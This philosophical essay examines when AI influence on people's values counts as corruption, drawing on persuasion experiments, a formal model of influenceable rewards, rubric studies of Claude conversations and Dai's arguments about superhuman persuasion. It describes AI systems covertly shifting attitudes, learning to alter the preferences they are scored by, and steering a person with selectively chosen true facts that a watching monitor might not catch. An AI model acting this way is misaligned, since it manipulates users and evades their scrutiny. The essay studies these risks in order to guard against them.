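Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied the influence of autocomplete suggestions in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some of them saw suggestions that favoured the tests. Afterwards, their attitudes were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. People who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing changed less, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect.

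In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about topics such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers warned some of them beforehand that the suggestions were biased and told others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot that argued for economists' consensus views was less persuasive when people heard that it was biased against their party. Perhaps people find it easier to resist a chatbot that argues with them than a tool that helps them write.

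The writers' new attitudes survived disclosure, but that doesn't show that they pass Colburn's test, because people can learn that a tool is biased without learning that it changed their minds. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. If a woman thinks "the suggestions were biased, but I ignored them", the real reason she has become keener on fracking may still be hidden from her. To apply the test properly, the researchers would have to show her how her answers had changed, explain the likely cause, and ask whether she stood by the new ones. They also measured only short-term effects, so even an attitude she stood by might not have lasted.

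### What the researchers didn't ask

Applying the other criteria requires information that these experiments mostly didn't collect. Nobody asked participants beforehand whether they would welcome a change in their moral outlook, or afterwards whether they minded how they had been influenced. Nobody tested whether participants would give up a new moral judgment when they heard a good objection but keep it when they heard a poor one. The conversations were also short and mostly between strangers, so we can learn little from them about someone who confides in the same chatbot every evening for years. Researchers have begun to look for distorted values in people's real conversations with AI, but in that setting they can't easily assign people at random to different influences.

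Even with a longer experiment, it would be hard to tell whether changes in people's values were authentic if only averages were reported. Suppose two people each become ten points more opposed to hunting after talking to a chatbot. One has checked its claims and thought about what they imply, as Marta did, and the other believes whatever it tells him. Both add the same amount to the average, although only the first has clearly changed her own mind.

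## Can the distinction be written down precisely enough for a machine to apply?

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to help people rethink hunting as Marta did, but never to convert them as the commune converted Paul. Telling the chatbot to satisfy people's preferences isn't enough, because it might change those preferences along the way. The engineers need a rule that a machine can follow to determine which changes the chatbot is allowed to cause.

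### A system that changes its own judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states this problem mathematically. Engineers often model a decision-making system as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the way of acting that earns the highest total score.

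The standard model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state" and give each cognitive state its own reward function. An action can then change the person as well as the world, so the system can alter the standard it is judged by. If one way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the system can choose it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which reward functions count.

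A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person scores an action, such as beliefs and moods, so it is broader than values in the thin sense. The model doesn't distinguish changes that aren't the person's own from changes that damage their values, so "corruption" covers both in this section.

Suppose a system can either leave a woman alone or change her values. By her present values, leaving her alone scores 5 and the change scores 2. By the values she would have afterwards, the change scores 9. If the system judges by her initial values, it compares 2 with 5 and leaves her alone. If it judges by the values she ends up with, it compares 9 with 5 and changes her. The numbers are the same whether the change comes from a music course that bores her at first or a drug that gets her addicted.

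The system could instead score each week by the values she has that week. Suppose it faces the same choice every week, and she judges the shift by her new values from the second week on. After n weeks, the totals are:

leaving her alone: 5n

shifting her: 2 + 9(n − 1) = 9n − 7

Shifting her scores higher from the second week on, and the gap keeps growing. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change only once and can't change back. If the long-run average score is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time are scored in roughly this way. That would include a platform like Finley's if its developers trained it for clicks over time.

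### Eight ways of keeping score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table applies them to the woman over two or more weeks, assuming her values would stay the same if the system left her alone.

| Objective | Whose values count | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Shifts her |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Shifts her |
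| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the system must not affect how they develop | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the set |
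| ParetoUD | All the sets she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as having no system | Leaves her alone |

Several of these resemble philosophical criteria. Initial reward is a kind of approval in advance, final reward is approval afterwards, and ParetoUD requires both. The idealised self is one way to specify the privileged reward.

Carroll and colleagues find that every objective either allows undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the system can do very little. Final reward is the most permissive, because the system can make people approve of whatever it did to them. The researchers compare it to the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery.

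The objectives that leave the woman alone aren't reliably safe either. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them at first, so a system that uses his initial values won't show him any. But if the system starts operating after his conversion, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he ever recovers, it will convert him again.

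Initial reward can even push people away from the values it is supposed to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. A system that judges by this ambition will push him into writing poetry, and will keep pushing after he has come to hate the life. Under myopic reward, a system looks only one step ahead, so it may choose clickbait that gets an immediate click but later makes the reader trust it less.

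ParetoUD is the most careful of the eight, and Carroll and colleagues propose it themselves. It allows the system to influence people, but only if none of their possible selves would rather the system had done nothing. This would rule out helping Brenda towards her conversion at the Vatican, because the atheist who set out on the trip would have objected. Like natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward, ParetoUD also requires knowing what would have happened without the system. That is hard to work out for someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for years.

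### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues also argue that no objective of this general kind can be right in every case. In their example, by Bob's original values, leaving him alone scores 10 and showing him conspiracy theories scores −100. By the values he holds once he is a conspiracy theorist, leaving him alone scores −100 and showing him more conspiracy theories scores 100.

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but if it does, she feels energised and then favours nudges, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores and how they change has to treat them alike.

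The obvious reply is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as whether Bob checked any of the claims or whether Diana had asked for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the two cases, but they doubt that engineers could collect everything relevant and express it as scores.

They also point out that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one set of values to another, and suggest that adding this might help represent autonomy. Suppose the woman in the earlier example could score the route as well as the result. She gives 6 to acquiring her new values by listening to music and 0 to acquiring them from a drug. A system that judges by her initial values will now offer her the music, since 6 is more than 5, but not the drug. This is an improvement because her approval now covers the means. But it works only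 if her present values are sound, since someone like Elsa, after her conversion, might give the drug a 10.

The main obstacle is deciding which changes count as corruption, not vagueness. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has decided how to score whole histories, engineers can turn the problem into a standard one with a fixed reward function by having the system keep track of everything that has happened so far. So if somebody could specify which histories count as corruption, a machine could in principle avoid them. That specification has to come from a view about what makes a change legitimate, which the mathematics can't provide.

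### A rubric for real conversations

Other researchers have written such views down in ordinary language and asked a language model to apply them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this with about 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. A small model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 using written instructions.

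One of the scales, "value judgment distortion potential", measures roughly how far someone hands their moral judgments over to the chatbot. It measures a risk, not whether the person's values have changed. A user who occasionally asks the chatbot's opinion about a minor lapse gets a mild rating. The rating is severe if she repeatedly asks whether she is a good person, or says she trusts the chatbot's judgment more than her own. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were rated severe.

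A separate rubric covers cases where the distortion has actually happened. It requires that the user took on a value from the conversation and later regretted or disowned it because the chatbot had influenced them. It exempts "genuine moral learning", in which the user reflects on what the chatbot said and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. Sharma and colleagues found no conversations that met this rubric among the 1.5 million. They did find signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018 per cent.

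It would be a mistake to find this very reassuring. The rubric can detect distortion only if the user comes to regret it and tells the chatbot so in the same conversation. The researchers also had little chance to test it. They checked their main scales against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. Of the 350 ratings, the model matched 74 per cent exactly and 96 per cent to within one level on a four-level scale. But they couldn't find any positive examples on which to check the rubric for actual value distortion. (They do report that conversations with this kind of distortion got unusually few thumbs-up in a separate sample that users had rated, so the classifier presumably flagged some there.)

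The rubric is based mainly on whether the person endorses the change on reflection. It is also based partly on how the change came about, since its signs of legitimate development include pushing back and arriving at a view that feels integrated. These criteria work well for Daniel and Marta, but the thorough convert also passes. If a chatbot had converted Paul, he might describe exactly the clarity and relief that count as signs of healthy development under the rubric.

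The rubric could also misclassify people who change their minds for good reasons and are unhappy about it. Suppose the army officer had argued with a chatbot instead of a pacifist friend. He might well write, "You convinced me, and I wish you hadn't." The rubric's examples of distortion include a user whose moral framework has shifted because of the chatbot in ways they find troubling. It also treats "I've decided" as a better sign than "you convinced me", although the second may be an honest way to credit a good argument.

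The scale for distortion potential has a different weakness, because it is based on whether users ask for verdicts and chatbots give them. If the chatbot with a hidden aim in the Hong Kong experiment raised considerations but never gave a verdict, it could closely match the scale's description of good behaviour, which is to help users clarify their values and offer several perspectives.

User satisfaction is also a poor safeguard. In the sample with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential got more approval than average. These users might have preferred a different reply, but they evidently didn't mind much at the time.

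### A benchmark that sides with the user

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots on six kinds of behaviour meant to support people's control over their own lives. In each of the 500 questions in one test, Avoid Value Manipulation, an imaginary user has a very unusual value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional, such as money. The chatbot scores well if it accepts the value and helps the user act on it, and badly if it steers the user towards the conventional option.

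A language model wrote the questions, and another scored the answers by subtracting points from a maximum of ten. The 25 chatbots averaged 42.1 per cent on this test. Meta's models averaged 56.2 per cent. Anthropic's averaged 25.1 per cent, the lowest of any developer, although they did best overall across the six behaviours.

The researchers also had 468 people assess 900 answers from across the benchmark, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scoring model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So the model seems to apply the rubric at least as consistently as people do, but this doesn't show that it is the right rubric.

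The test treats the user's present values as authoritative, much as initial reward does. It doesn't measure whether the user has reflected on a value or how they acquired it. That is reasonable for a harmless love of palindromes, and Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values partly to avoid questions about harm to other people. But if we applied the same principle more widely, a chatbot would have to help Elsa give her savings to the cult without trying to talk her out of it.

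It would also limit how a chatbot could help someone grow. Another of the six tests rewards chatbots for correcting factual mistakes without being asked, so a chatbot could still tell Marta that many deer die slowly from bad shots. It would have less justification for suggesting that she ought to care about this, or for trying to get her to see that deer are beautiful. The benchmark therefore relies on a fairly sharp line between facts and values, and much of what changes people's values falls near that line.

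The two rubrics can also conflict. Suppose a man wants help turning down a well-paid job because the company's name isn't a palindrome. Under the benchmark, the chatbot should help him write the letter. On Sharma and colleagues' scale, first asking him what he wants from a job would be good behaviour. That question might help him understand his values, or it might be a polite way of telling him to take the job. A rule against steering has to distinguish the two, even though the wording may be identical.

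### Permitting corruption and blocking growth

Any rule like this will sometimes permit corruption and sometimes block growth, and making it stricter usually means permitting less corruption but blocking more growth. If corruption is rare, most of the changes flagged by even a fairly accurate test will be good ones. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 changes are corrupt, and that a test catches 9 of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. It will flag about 50 good changes, or more than five for every corrupt one it catches. That might be acceptable if the chatbot responds to a flag by asking the user a question, but much less so if it refuses to discuss the subject.

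Nora Ammann counts obstructing legitimate value change as a separate risk from causing illegitimate change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If developers train the chatbot on his initial preferences, it will probably encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

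Neither rubric is well suited to catching this, because both are designed to detect a chatbot that pushes people to change their values rather than one that keeps them from changing. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as value distortion when a chatbot only validates judgments the user already holds, and Sturgeon and colleagues' test rewards a chatbot for going along with the user's values.

Corruption can reasonably be considered the worse mistake, because a thorough enough corruption can take away someone's ability to object to it, whereas a person whose growth is blocked is no worse off than before and can try again. But trying again is less likely to help if the same chatbot is there every time. Blocked growth is also harder to detect, because people don't usually miss values they never came to hold. Ernest doesn't regret failing to become a feminist, so a rubric that relies on regret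 would miss anything wrong with what his teachers did.

How strict a rule should be also depends on what it restricts. A rule that chatbots must not hide an aim of changing someone's values would block very little growth, since Daniel's friend could have been open about wanting him to love jazz. A rule that chatbots must not raise moral considerations unless the user asks would block much more. If Ernest had asked a chatbot following that rule to improve his sermon against votes for women, it would have had to polish his sentences without mentioning any of the arguments in his aunt's book.

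## Do the tests survive a persuader far more skilled than the person judging?

Rules against lying and hidden aims would block very little growth, but a sufficiently skilled system could obey both and still lead a person to almost any value. Suppose Marta never met the colleague who talked her out of hunting, and instead spends her evenings discussing deer with an AI system. Everything it tells her is true, and its arguments look valid to her and to her friends. If she asks where it is trying to lead her or what it has left out, it tells her, though the list of omissions is always longer than she could read. But it can predict her reactions far better than she can, and it uses these predictions to decide what to say and when.

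Such a system could lead Marta to very different values using only true facts about deer and other wild animals. Many deer die slowly from bad shots, which might lead her to sell her rifle. Many of the deer that hunters used to shoot now starve in winter, which might lead her to hunt more. Most wild animals die young and often painfully, which might lead her to conclude that it would be better if there were none. If there are 20 such considerations and she has the patience for five, there are 1,860,480 ways to choose and order them. Her colleague could have thought of a few of these and guessed which would work. A system that predicts her well could search for one that leads her to the value it is aiming for.

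This case is hypothetical, because the chatbots in experiments so far had much smaller effects, most of which faded. It is still a useful test because it leaves out the lies, drugs and threats that make other cases easy to judge.

### Values in unfamiliar territory

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, argued in 2018 that even AI systems that were trying to help could corrupt people's values. Corruption here means damage to someone's values, whether or not the change is their own.

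Dai's argument starts from two well-known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. They often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data (distributional shift), and they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. For instance, an image classifier may misidentify an animal after changes to the picture that a person can hardly see. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of these weaknesses. People learn what to care about in a limited range of circumstances, and outside that range their value judgments may be more or less random.

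A well-meaning AI could take people outside this range in several ways. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development didn't keep up. It could offer them pleasures that parts of the human motivational system can't resist, like much stronger versions of today's video games. If it tried to find out what someone wanted most by showing her option after option and keeping whatever she liked best, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples. If she asked it for moral arguments, it might come up with some that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

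Dai had thought of the flaws in human judgment as similar to software bugs, which cause trouble only in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning convinced him that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, surrounded by many where they behave badly.

It isn't obvious what would count as a mistake, though. A classifier that labels a dog as a loaf of bread is wrong because the picture shows a dog. If a strange situation leads Marta to a new value, there may be nothing comparable for her to be wrong about, since her values are supposed to be the standard. When someone raised this objection, Dai replied that it doesn't seem right to treat random behaviour as a person's real values. This is a good reply, because if Marta's reaction depends on which remark she hears first, it is a poor guide to what she cares about. But this shows only that her reaction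 is arbitrary, not which value she should have instead.

Dai also worried that people would use AI to deliberately change others' values. He thought attackers would have an advantage because they can easily measure success by checking whether the target now accepts the value. Defenders would have to teach a system to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and it is unclear how to do that. Someone could refuse all outside contact, even with friends who might be passing on another system's arguments, but she would lose most of her chances to learn.

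### Can people reason their way out?

Another AI safety researcher replied that people have a defence image classifiers lack, because they can reason explicitly and often know when a situation is beyond their understanding. A classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to ones it classifies correctly. People's quick reactions may be equally unreliable in strange situations, but explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from those in which humans evolved.

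Dai accepted that slow discussion among friendly people might eventually reach correct judgments, but he thought it could go wrong for a long time first, and might succeed only for the few people who are especially good at it. He thought people have some protection because intuition and reasoning can check each other. If an argument leads Marta to conclude that an empty forest would be best, she may feel that something has gone wrong even if she can't find the bad step. But the two can err in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion and reasons her way to it. People also sometimes trust one so completely that they ignore the other. Dai suggested that Nazism and cults could be cases where human persuaders had already got past these checks. A system with nearly two million sequences to choose from could presumably avoid the ones that would make Marta uneasy.

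Explicit reasoning has also been most reliable on questions where people can check the answer, and Marta can't check whether the world would be better without wild animals.

Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, agreed with much of what Dai said. He accepted that some inputs lead people to behave badly, and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating people's values. He doubted that the comparison with machine learning added much, since the remedies seemed quite different. He also thought his time was better spent on getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want.

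Dai and Christiano later put rough numbers on their disagreement in the comments on Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. Dai guessed that failures to deliberate correctly would reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed a 10 per cent reduction from failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10 per cent from harder ones. Their guesses cover every kind of bad deliberation, including people talking themselves into bad ideas without help from AI. Even with his lower estimate, Christiano considered the problem about as important as AI alignment.

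Christiano's essay also shows why a general ban on persuasion wouldn't help. He would like people to work out what they want without having to compete with each other, perhaps by leaving AI systems to compete on their behalf. But people deliberate partly by talking to each other, and they can use the same conversations to manipulate each other.

Dai still considers the problem neglected. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list of problems he thinks more people need to recognise, includes distributional shift in humans and manipulation by AI, whether intentional or not. "Superpersuasion" is also a topic in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a 2026 interview with him by the research organisation Forethought.

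In recent comments, Dai gives a reason to expect AI to become better at convincing people than at making philosophical progress. AI training needs either huge amounts of data or quick, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. It is much easier to find out whether an argument convinced someone than whether it was correct.

He also points out that arguments have counterarguments, which have their own replies, and that nobody knows how far people need to follow them to solve a problem. If every argument has three replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049. Philosophers who have read the same arguments still disagree about what follows from them. So when Marta asks for the other side, the system can give her an honest selection, but she can't tell whether a different honest selection would have changed her mind.

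### The criteria one at a time

Suppose that after a year of these conversations, Marta believes it would be best if there were no wild animals, and she devotes her life to that cause.

She endorses her new value wholeheartedly because the system predicted which considerations would leave her with doubts and avoided them. The system could have led her to endorse the opposite value just as sincerely.

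If the person being persuaded reads a transcript of every conversation with the system, she won't find a remark to object to. She might object once she learns that the system chose those remarks for their effect on her, so Christman's and Colburn's tests could still detect a problem. But a skilled enough system could lead her only to values that she would keep after learning this.

The system didn't bypass her capacities for assessing her values. It worked through them, much as Diana's plan worked through Ernie's.

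Reasons changed her mind, and good enough reasons would change it back. But she is so easy to steer because she responds to reasons. The system might have had much more trouble with Paul, who listens only to his leader.

Approval in advance is a more reliable test because it comes before the system's influence. If she asked it to help her care more about animals' pain, and it did only that, her approval counts for a lot. But if she agreed only to talk about hunting, she didn't approve any particular change, and the system could win her consent to changes one step at a time, as happened to Lena.

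A better-informed Marta would know all 20 considerations, so nobody could mislead her by leaving some out. But her verdict might still depend on the order she learned them in, and perhaps only something like the system itself could work out what she would say.

| Criterion | Does Marta's change pass? | How much the criterion still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | Yes | Very little, since she would have endorsed the opposite too |
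| Accepting the history | Probably | Somewhat, if she learns how the system chose its remarks |
| No bypassing | Yes | Only against methods such as drugs and implants |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Yes | It shows that she would respond to a good objection if she met one |
| Approval in advance | Only if she approved of this change | A lot, for changes she can describe beforehand |
| A better-informed self | Nobody can tell | In principle, against misleading omissions |

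Most of the criteria therefore count the change as Marta's own. Perhaps it is, and she just has little reason to trust it. When her colleague kept quiet about the starving deer, one set of figures could have corrected her view. In this case there may be no single missing fact, and anything else the system tells her could move her further in the same direction.

### What agreement is worth

If Marta considers an argument carefully and accepts it, that is normally some evidence that the argument is good. The more often she would also accept a bad argument, the weaker that evidence is.

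Suppose that 100 of 200 proposed changes to people's values would be improvements. A human arguer persuades people to accept 60 of the improvements and 20 of the other changes. Since 60 of the 80 accepted changes are improvements, knowing that people accepted a change raises the probability that it is an improvement from 50 per cent to 75 per cent. A much more skilled system persuades people to accept 95 of the improvements and 90 of the others. Now only 95 of the 185 accepted changes, or about 51 per cent, are improvements. People accept more good changes than before, but their agreement is almost no evidence of which changes are good.

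A refusal is equally informative with either persuader, because the chance that a rejected change would have been an improvement is one in three for both (40 out of 120 for the human and 5 out of 15 for the system). But people reject so few of the system's proposals that they will rarely have this evidence.

Asking more people doesn't help much either. If three people independently accept a human arguer's proposal, the probability that it is an improvement rises to about 96 per cent. If ten people independently accept one of the system's proposals, it rises only to about 63 per cent. And their judgments may not be independent if the same system has talked to all of them.

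These numbers are invented, and they assume that half of the system's proposals are improvements. If nine out of ten were, just over 90 per cent of the changes that people accepted would be improvements. But nearly all of our confidence in those changes would come from knowing what kinds of changes the system proposes, rather than from people's agreement.

The calculation also assumes that whether a change is an improvement doesn't depend on whether people accept it. If an improvement were whatever people accept after hearing the arguments, nobody could accept a bad change, and the persuader's skill would be no cause for worry. Realists can take the assumption literally. A constructivist could count a change as an improvement if it fits the values the person had beforehand, and an expressivist would sort the proposed changes by her own standards. People who disagree about the standard can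 still share the worry, provided they all think the system is about as good at getting people to accept bad changes as good ones.

### Could it have argued for the opposite?

In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), the programmer Vitalik Buterin recommends ways of reasoning that people can't easily use to justify whatever they already wanted. He says that arguments that can justify any conclusion don't support any particular one. Like Carlsmith's test, this suggests asking whether the system could have persuaded Marta that wild animals are precious.

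Nobody can repeat Marta's year, but researchers with access to the system could randomly split 200 similar volunteers into two equal groups. The system would argue for a value with one group and for the opposite value with the other, much as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories. If it persuaded 90 people in each group, at least 90 of those 180 would hold a mistaken value, whichever value that was. Because the experiment would change people's values, the researchers should probably choose a subject that matters less than the future of wild animals.

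Unlike the researchers, Marta couldn't run this test. The test also measures the persuader more than any particular change. A good barrister could have argued for the other side, but that doesn't show that her client is guilty. A sufficiently skilled system would do badly on this test whatever the subject, even when it persuaded a cruel man to be kind. The test shows that his agreement is weak evidence, but his change may still have been good.

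### What was it trying to do?

Following manipulator-focused views, we could examine the system's aim instead of Marta's mind. One system might choose remarks because they bear on her question, and another because they will turn her against wild animals. If we know she talked to the first kind, we have some reason to trust the result, even if the second would have told her the same things.

Marta can ask the system about its aim, but she can't check the answer herself. The developers are better able to check it, as are outside auditors if the developers give them access. They could look at the system's instructions and training, and at whether it answers the same question differently for people who would react differently. That last check would need careful interpretation, because good teachers also adapt what they say to their students.

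Knowing the aim may not be enough. If Dai is right, a system that aims only to help could still come up with a wrong but irresistible argument. And if its developers trained it on users' approval, it might have learned to choose remarks for their effect without anyone intending it.

### Asking someone else

It would be better evidence if people who had never talked to the system reached the same value by other routes. Marta can partly check this herself by asking her friends, reading books older than the system, and asking AI systems from other developers. But if most people consult the same few systems, she may find it hard to get an independent opinion.

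Other AI systems may also share the first one's mistakes. Images that fool one classifier tend to fool classifiers with different designs, and arguments that mislead one AI system might likewise mislead others. In a 2026 Forethought podcast that discusses looking for convergence, host Fin Moorhouse doubts that AI systems can evaluate themselves as well as they would need to. The podcast also discusses whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, since it is hard to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own level.

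Marta could have a second system watch the first. Christiano has argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one, because an equally capable defender can predict the same effects. Suppose the first system considers several natural remarks each time and always picks the one most likely to move Marta toward its conclusion. After a few such remarks, the second system could notice that Marta's errors keep pushing her in the same direction.

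But good reasoning can also keep pushing someone in the same direction. The second system has no access to the remarks that the first one rejected, so it may be unable to distinguish the first system steering Marta from Marta following the evidence. Christiano thinks this can happen only when the right conclusion depends on information that other people have but Marta and her own system lack. That may be fairly common in discussions of values, where people learn a lot from each other's experience.

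Marta would also need a reason to trust the second system. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that an AI tool for improving people's reasoning could be highly optimised for the wrong thing, without anyone knowing how to detect that it was subtly wrong.

### Being able to go back

A mistaken value does less harm if the person can give it up later. But Marta would need to be able to reconsider without the system's help, since a system that can lead her anywhere can also lead her back to where she started. She could stop using it for three months, spend time with people who disagree with her, and see whether she still wants to get rid of wild animals. Her friends could check that she had done this. If she still held the value, they would find it harder to tell whether it had lasted for good reasons or because the system had picked one that would last.

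It is easier to keep the consequences reversible. Marta's bank could delay a large transfer to her new cause without judging whether the cause was a good one. Christiano would be most inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible, because he especially worries that people will lock in bad views. For example, someone might ask an AI system to make sure she never changes her mind again. A legislature could forbid developers to offer this, and courts could enforce the ban without deciding which views were bad.

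A drawback of the law is that it might also prevent Marta from binding herself in advance to ignore a system she expected to mislead her.

### Deciding on standards beforehand

As a milder precaution, Marta could list, before the first conversation, the steps she will take before acting on a new value. She might decide to wait three months, read the best opposing case by someone who doesn't use the system, and explain her new view to an old friend. The friend should keep the list, because the system might persuade Marta that the steps no longer applied. The friend could then check whether Marta had waited and done the reading without judging the value itself.

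Standards about which values to accept are riskier. At the seminary, Ernest might have promised to reject any idea that seemed to subvert God's plan, and his teachers would gladly have held him to it. Marta's list should probably restrict how she changes her mind, not what she ends up valuing. But she could then meet every condition and still want to empty the forests.

Dai hopes for a standard for judging philosophical arguments that everyone could share. He thinks this would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what counts as good philosophical reasoning, with a solution so convincing that everyone ended up agreeing with it. The hope isn't absurd, since mathematicians mostly agree about what counts as a proof. Anyone who understood such a standard could use it to check an argument about values, perhaps with a computer's help.

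Many people would judge a theory of reasoning by whether it threatened beliefs they already held. The methods that could win them over might work equally well for a false theory. A superhuman persuader could presumably get everyone to agree on a false theory, so it would matter a great deal whether people settled on a theory before such a system existed. Dai thinks settling on one could take decades, which is one of his reasons for wanting to pause AI development.

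### New values and harmful ideas

All these precautions also make it harder to learn from unfamiliar values, and people who refuse to consider new values may miss the best ones. But people who consider everything will eventually come across a trap, if there are any. A trap here is a value that most people adopt for good once they seriously consider it, and that is much worse than what they would otherwise have come to value.

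Some religions and political movements have spread very widely, but none has won over most of the people who merely considered it. A system that could test ideas on simulated people might find far more contagious ones. Avoiding every contagious idea wouldn't help, since good ideas are often contagious too. People would have to tell the good ideas from the bad without considering any of them closely enough to be won over.

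One suggestion is to listen only to value systems whose followers are taught to keep listening to others. This would rule out a sect that taught its members to hear all criticism as temptation. But a subtler sect could pass this test by praising open-mindedness while making every alternative look foolish.

Cryptographers can prove that a secret has some property without revealing the secret. If Alice has found a new value system, she might be able to use such a proof to show Bob that it has some property they both care about, without exposing him to the system itself. But they would have to define the property exactly, and it is hard to see how they could do that for goodness.

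Researchers might also test a new argument on a simulated person first and inspect the simulation to see whether she accepted it for good reasons or because it exploited some flaw in her brain. They would need to know which ways of changing one's mind are flaws, and the novel that turns altruists into egoists suggests they wouldn't always agree.

Some communities will prefer to keep new ideas out. AI could make this much easier by writing novels that share the community's values, teaching its children, and monitoring what they read. Dai pointed out that people who are sure their values need no improvement can tell their AI systems to block any message that might change those values, while people who are less sure have to keep listening, which leaves them open to attack. So Ernest's teachers might be safer from a superhuman persuader than his aunt, whose willingness to read a radical book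 would be a weakness.

A more open community could ask a few volunteers to consider a new value while everyone else waits. If the volunteers came back delighted, the others would be much like someone whose friends have all become vampires and say it is fabulous. The others could use Franklin-Hall's test and ask the volunteers what they used to care about and why it had seemed worth caring about. If the volunteers could no longer say, the others would have good reason to stay away. If the volunteers could explain, they might still have fallen into a trap, but the others could at least argue with them about it.
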